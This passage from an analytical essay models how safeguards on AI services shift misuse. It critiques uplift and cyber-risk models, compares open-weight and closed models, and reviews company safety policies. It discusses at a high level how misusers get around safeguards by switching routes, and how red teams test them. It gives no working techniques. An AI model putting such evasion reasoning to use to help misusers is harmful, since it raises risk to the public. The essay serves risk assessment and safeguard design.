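| | Weeks needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 4 | 50% | $100 million |
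| Assistant with safeguards | 10 | 10% | $20 million |
| No assistant | 12 | 5% | $10 million |

The safeguards cut the uplift from $90 million to $10 million entirely by making novices give up, so the model includes one kind of adaptation. The evaluation includes another, because testers choose their own tactics and can start with the requests they find easiest.

### Whether cautious assumptions are enough

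Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They accept that some are false but say that all "can be made conservative", so that the estimate errs on the high side. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. Another is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant.

Entering a higher number of attempts doesn't guarantee a conservative estimate. Suppose the assistant's release persuades ten more novices a year to try. The true harm is then $40 million with the assistant and still $10 million without it, so the uplift is $30 million. If a cautious developer enters 20 attempts instead of ten, the formula uses 20 both with and without the assistant, and the estimated uplift is $40 million minus $20 million, or $20 million. The developer would have to enter 30 attempts to get the right answer. It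 would be simpler to use a separate number for each case.

The assumption about requests is easier to defend. A real novice needs particular answers at particular stages, while testers may work through the set of requests in any order, so they have more freedom than real novices. This is conservative as long as the set includes the requests that a blocked novice might make instead. The developer relies on expert judgment to make sure that it does.

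The safety case also assumes that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold through only one pathway, based on experts' assessment of tests of the assistant's abilities. This assumption is not among the six, but it matters most for displacement. Suppose the threshold is $50 million a year, and that a second pathway, which nobody can use without the assistant, attracts two attempts a year and succeeds 10% of the time. At $100 million per success, it adds $20 million a year, so experts could reasonably decide that it needs no safeguards. Lengthening the main pathway from four weeks to ten makes four of its ten novices give up. If they try the second pathway instead, its expected harm rises to $60 million. With the $10 million from the main pathway, the total is $70 million, which exceeds the threshold even though the assistant is no better at helping with the second pathway than before.

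Clymer and colleagues recognize that a class of harm with many routes is difficult to cover. They suggest testing a task that is particularly easy or particularly close to harmless uses, because users who can't get help with that task probably can't get help with the others. This is best-response reasoning, and it works until the developer strengthens the safeguards on the chosen task. In the three-route example, testing only the chat application (route A) would be misleading once the developer had hardened it, because the programming interface (route B) would then be the easier route.

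The red team's rules could solve this problem within one service. Testers should have at least as much access to the model as novices will have, and they earn bonuses for success. If the developer let them use the chat application, the programming interface and the fine-tuning service (route C), the bonuses would give them good reason to find the easiest of the three.

The safety case also has to allow for safeguards that suddenly stop working. In a simulation with example figures, Clymer and colleagues find that the risk would take three months to cross the threshold, so a promise to respond within one month seems adequate. They assume that publicity about the weakness does not change how often people attempt misuse. If the risk rose linearly, tripling its rate of increase would remove the two-month margin.

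Even a cautious estimate of harm may not help a developer rank safeguards. Suppose a new filter lowers the true expected harm from $40 million to $35 million, while the developer's cautious estimate falls from $60 million to $36 million. Both estimates are valid upper limits, and either could support a claim that the risk is below a $70 million threshold. But the difference between them is $24 million, which overstates the filter's true benefit of $5 million.

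### Nine models of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have unrestricted use of an AI system, and estimate how much it helps them. Each of their nine models combines a type of attacker, a target and a method, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Expected annual harm is the product of four factors:

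number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They estimate the factors first for attackers who get no useful help from AI, and then for attackers whose AI has a given score on tests of hacking skill. For one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies, nine human experts made the estimates for attackers with AI. For the other eight models, a language model made these estimates instead. Both gave estimates for the ransomware model, and the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

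The results suggest that the best AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with no single factor responsible in all seven. The models allow attackers to respond to new opportunities, since the numbers of attackers and attempts can both rise as AI improves, but they don't include how attackers would respond to new defenses.

To calculate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. The steps are "tactics" from the MITRE ATT&CK knowledge base, such as gaining initial access or moving between computers on a network. They then use Shapley values to divide the effect of AI among the tactics. Because they work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, the order of the tactics makes no difference and the calculation becomes very simple:

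score of a tactic = log(probability with AI / probability without AI)

They report each score as a percentage of the total size of all the scores. The following figures are invented.

| Tactic | Probability without AI | Probability with AI | Share of the AI effect | Attack success if a defender halves this tactic's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.5 | 0.75 | 37% | 0.15 |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% | 0.15 |
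| Impact (doing the damage) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 63% | 0.15 |
| Whole attack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% | |

### What the ranking of tactics can tell a defender

Murray and colleagues name five tactics as the most influential: execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement (spreading through a network) and privilege escalation (gaining greater control over a computer). Their summary lists only the first three. The pattern also varies between scenarios, with initial access ranking near the top in some and having a negative score in others. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities.

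The ranking identifies the steps where AI has helped attackers most. Defenders could use it to decide which older defenses to review first, and researchers to decide which AI abilities need better tests.

The scores don't show which step a defender should block. In the table, halving the probability that any one tactic succeeds halves the probability that the whole attack succeeds, from 0.3 to 0.15. Execution is therefore as good a place to intervene as impact, even though AI has not affected execution. The best choice depends on how much each defense would cost and how far it would lower the probability, neither of which the scores measure.

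The ranking also leaves out displacement, where attackers switch tactics to get around a defense. Every tactic in a model is necessary for the attack, so in fault tree terms each model has only one minimal cut set. Attackers in the model can't avoid a hardened step, just as they couldn't avoid the account checks that all three routes shared, but real attackers sometimes can. Murray and colleagues mention Clop, a ransomware group that used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but increasingly only steals them. In a model where encryption is necessary, a defense that halved its success would halve the number of successful attacks, but the same defense would have no effect on a group that no longer encrypts files.

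Murray and colleagues left out alternative paths for practical reasons. They considered attack trees, but computer networks differ too much for one tree to represent them, little data exists on each kind of network, and experts would have had to estimate far more probabilities. They do allow alternatives within a tactic, which can contain several techniques. Sometimes the attacker can try them all, and sometimes the attacker must choose one. Modeling that choice requires a rule for how attackers choose, which could be anything from fixed shares to best response.

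Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they describe defenders' reactions in much less detail, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Their estimates therefore assume that defenses stay roughly as they are. The nine models are also not linked. If better protection drove ransomware groups from large companies to small ones, an analyst who updated only the large-company model would record a fall in risk and miss the rise for small companies. Murray and colleagues say that estimating the change in total cyber risk would take many more models.

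Murray and colleagues also leave out the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, because attackers could still get around the safeguards on leading models. They suggest multiplying the risk by this probability. Suppose a developer improved its safeguards until only 20% of attackers got through. Multiplying by 0.2 would cut the estimated risk by 80%. That would be right for attacks that use this developer's model, but not for cyberattacks in general if the blocked attackers could get similar help elsewhere.

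### A route outside the developer's control

Misusers can get help from, for example, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that the model's developer can't monitor how people use it or recall the copies, and that users can switch off any filters that come with it. The safeguards on a closed service don't affect this route to harm.

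Open-weight models usually trail the best closed models by only a matter of months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found a similar lag for a newer model. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months since January 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

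The lag between open and closed models differs by kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private and four to six months on public ones. OpenAI's open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons in August 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

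The calculations here require a gap in success probability, which a gap in months does not provide. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gives figures closer to this. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. However, someone who made seven attempts with Kimi K3 at the same odds would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would be harder in reality, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Cost may not be much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another.

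There is less evidence on whether blocked misusers move to these models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks. But to measure switching, companies would have to compare their records of the same attackers.

### Harm through the service and total harm

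Suppose an attacker who uses an open-weight model succeeds with probability 0.3, and attackers take the route most likely to succeed. If the developer hardens its chat application and programming interface until attacks through either one succeed with probability 0.3, total harm falls from 0.5 to 0.3 per attempt. If it hardens them further, attackers switch to the open-weight model. Harm through the developer's service then falls to zero, but total harm stays at 0.3.

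The table shows what happens under three models of attackers when the developer hardens both A and B to 0.05. It assumes attackers currently follow logit choice with k = 10, except in the last row, where about 9% of all attempts use route D and the developer sees the same shares as before on its own three routes.

| Attackers | Harm through the service | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 0.427 → 0.046 (−89%) | 0.453 → 0.073 (−84%) |
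| Logit choice | 0.427 → 0.017 (−96%) | 0.453 → 0.248 (−45%) |
| Best response | 0.5 → 0 (−100%) | 0.5 → 0.3 (−40%) |

The more readily attackers switch to other services, the better safeguards look when measured by misuse of the developer's own service, and the worse they look when measured by total misuse. A developer that sees misuse of its service almost disappear may have prevented most of it, or may have moved much of it to places it can't observe.

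The benefit can also shrink over time. If D's success probability rose by 0.05 every two months, it would reach 0.4 after four months and 0.5 after eight. Hardening A and B would then reduce total harm from best-responding attackers by 0.2 at first, 0.1 after four months and nothing after eight. The safeguards would still have been useful, because others could have used those months to prepare. AISI describes the lag in cyber abilities as time for defenders to act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A developer that released a more capable model during those months would also have a new gap to protect.

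A third quantity is the harm the service adds, which is total harm minus what it would be if the service didn't exist. At present this is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The answer depends on what attackers would use instead. Clymer and colleagues calculate added harm by comparison with a world in which "no AI assistant" is available. If people without any AI succeeded with probability 0.1, the service would appear to add 0.4, twice as much as when the comparison includes route D.

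Including other models in the comparison is more realistic, but it can make every company appear to add no harm. Suppose two companies offer equally unprotected services on which half of attempts succeed, and attackers have no other route. If either company withdrew its service, attackers would switch to the other and total harm would stay the same. Neither company therefore adds harm by this measure, even though the two services together account for all of it. This is the problem of tied routes again, except that a different company controls each route.

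### What company policies count

Company policies mostly base their thresholds and safeguards on what the company's own models could do. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe risks include a model "materially" contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. To judge how much a model helps novices with known biological or chemical threats, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps the measured contribution from shrinking each time a competitor releases a capable model, but it also means the measure does not estimate how much total harm would change today.

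Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes between the risk from the company's own models and the combined risk from all developers. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. In the version in force since July 2026, it argues that the combined risk is what matters to society, and it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone, but it has made some commitments that depend on its competitors doing the same.

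Anthropic's safeguards still address misuse through its own models. The company plans to maintain or improve its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other developers do. The recommended industry standard is that individuals and small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a developer's products or stealing its models. Including theft is useful because a stolen model can be used without the safeguards on a service. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's regular risk reports are also meant to cover the full risk from its models, even where those models add little to what competitors' models make possible.

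OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

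The condition about overall risk applies to total harm, so it could permit a large change in a developer's safeguards. Suppose the developer has hardened A and B to 0.05 and then, because route D exists, loosens both to 0.25. Its safeguards are still more protective than D's. Under best response, total harm stays at 0.3. Under logit choice, total harm rises by 6%, from 0.248 to 0.263, while harm through the developer's service rises eightfold, from 0.017 to 0.135. Total harm would rise by more if many attackers lacked the skill or equipment to use an open-weight model, because they could not have used D anyway. A developer that wanted to rely on this condition would therefore need evidence that its own misusers could and would use D.

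An assessment of safeguards needs to measure both the harm done through a developer's own service and the total harm, including what misusers do elsewhere. A developer is responsible for its own service, and harm done through it is easier to measure, but total harm determines whether the public is any safer. A developer that reports only harm through its own service can count misuse that moved elsewhere as prevented, and one that reports only total harm can use a competitor's weak safeguards to justify its own.

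### How to report the value of a safeguard

A developer can make its assumptions about adaptation visible without settling how attackers behave. A report on a proposed safeguard would include the following:

1. The success probability of every known route, or the effort it takes, including routes through other companies' models. Each figure needs a range. If none of 30 test attempts succeeds, for example, the true probability could still be as high as about 10%.
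2. The gap between the best route and the next best. When the measure is effort, the same rule applies. If testers need 20 hours on one route and 30 on another, making the first take more than 30 hours gains nothing against attackers who choose the quicker one.
3. The attacker model, including whether attackers can give up or make more attempts.
4. The results under at least two attacker models, for both harm through the service and total harm. Fixed shares and best response are a natural pair, with logit choice as a third if the developer has data on how attackers have responded before.
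5. New tests of all routes after each change, including routes that the change was not supposed to affect. Clymer and colleagues already recommend testing throughout a model's deployment, perhaps by paying outsiders who find weaknesses. Such payments should cover every route, so that outsiders look for the easiest one.

For a proposal to harden only the chat application to 0.05, the main figures would be as follows.

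| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success probabilities of A, B, C and D | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Best route and next best | A, then B | B, then D |
| Gap between them | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harm through the service, fixed shares | 0.427 | 0.131 |
| Harm through the service, logit choice | 0.427 | 0.281 |
| Harm through the service, best response | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total harm, fixed shares | 0.453 | 0.157 |
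| Total harm, logit choice | 0.453 | 0.357 |
| Total harm, best response | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A manager who saw only the fixed-share figure for the service would expect a 69% reduction. In the full table, total harm falls by 20% to 65%. The table also shows that, if attackers take the best route, hardening B as well could remove all the remaining harm through the service but lower total harm by at most 0.1, because attackers would switch to the open-weight model.
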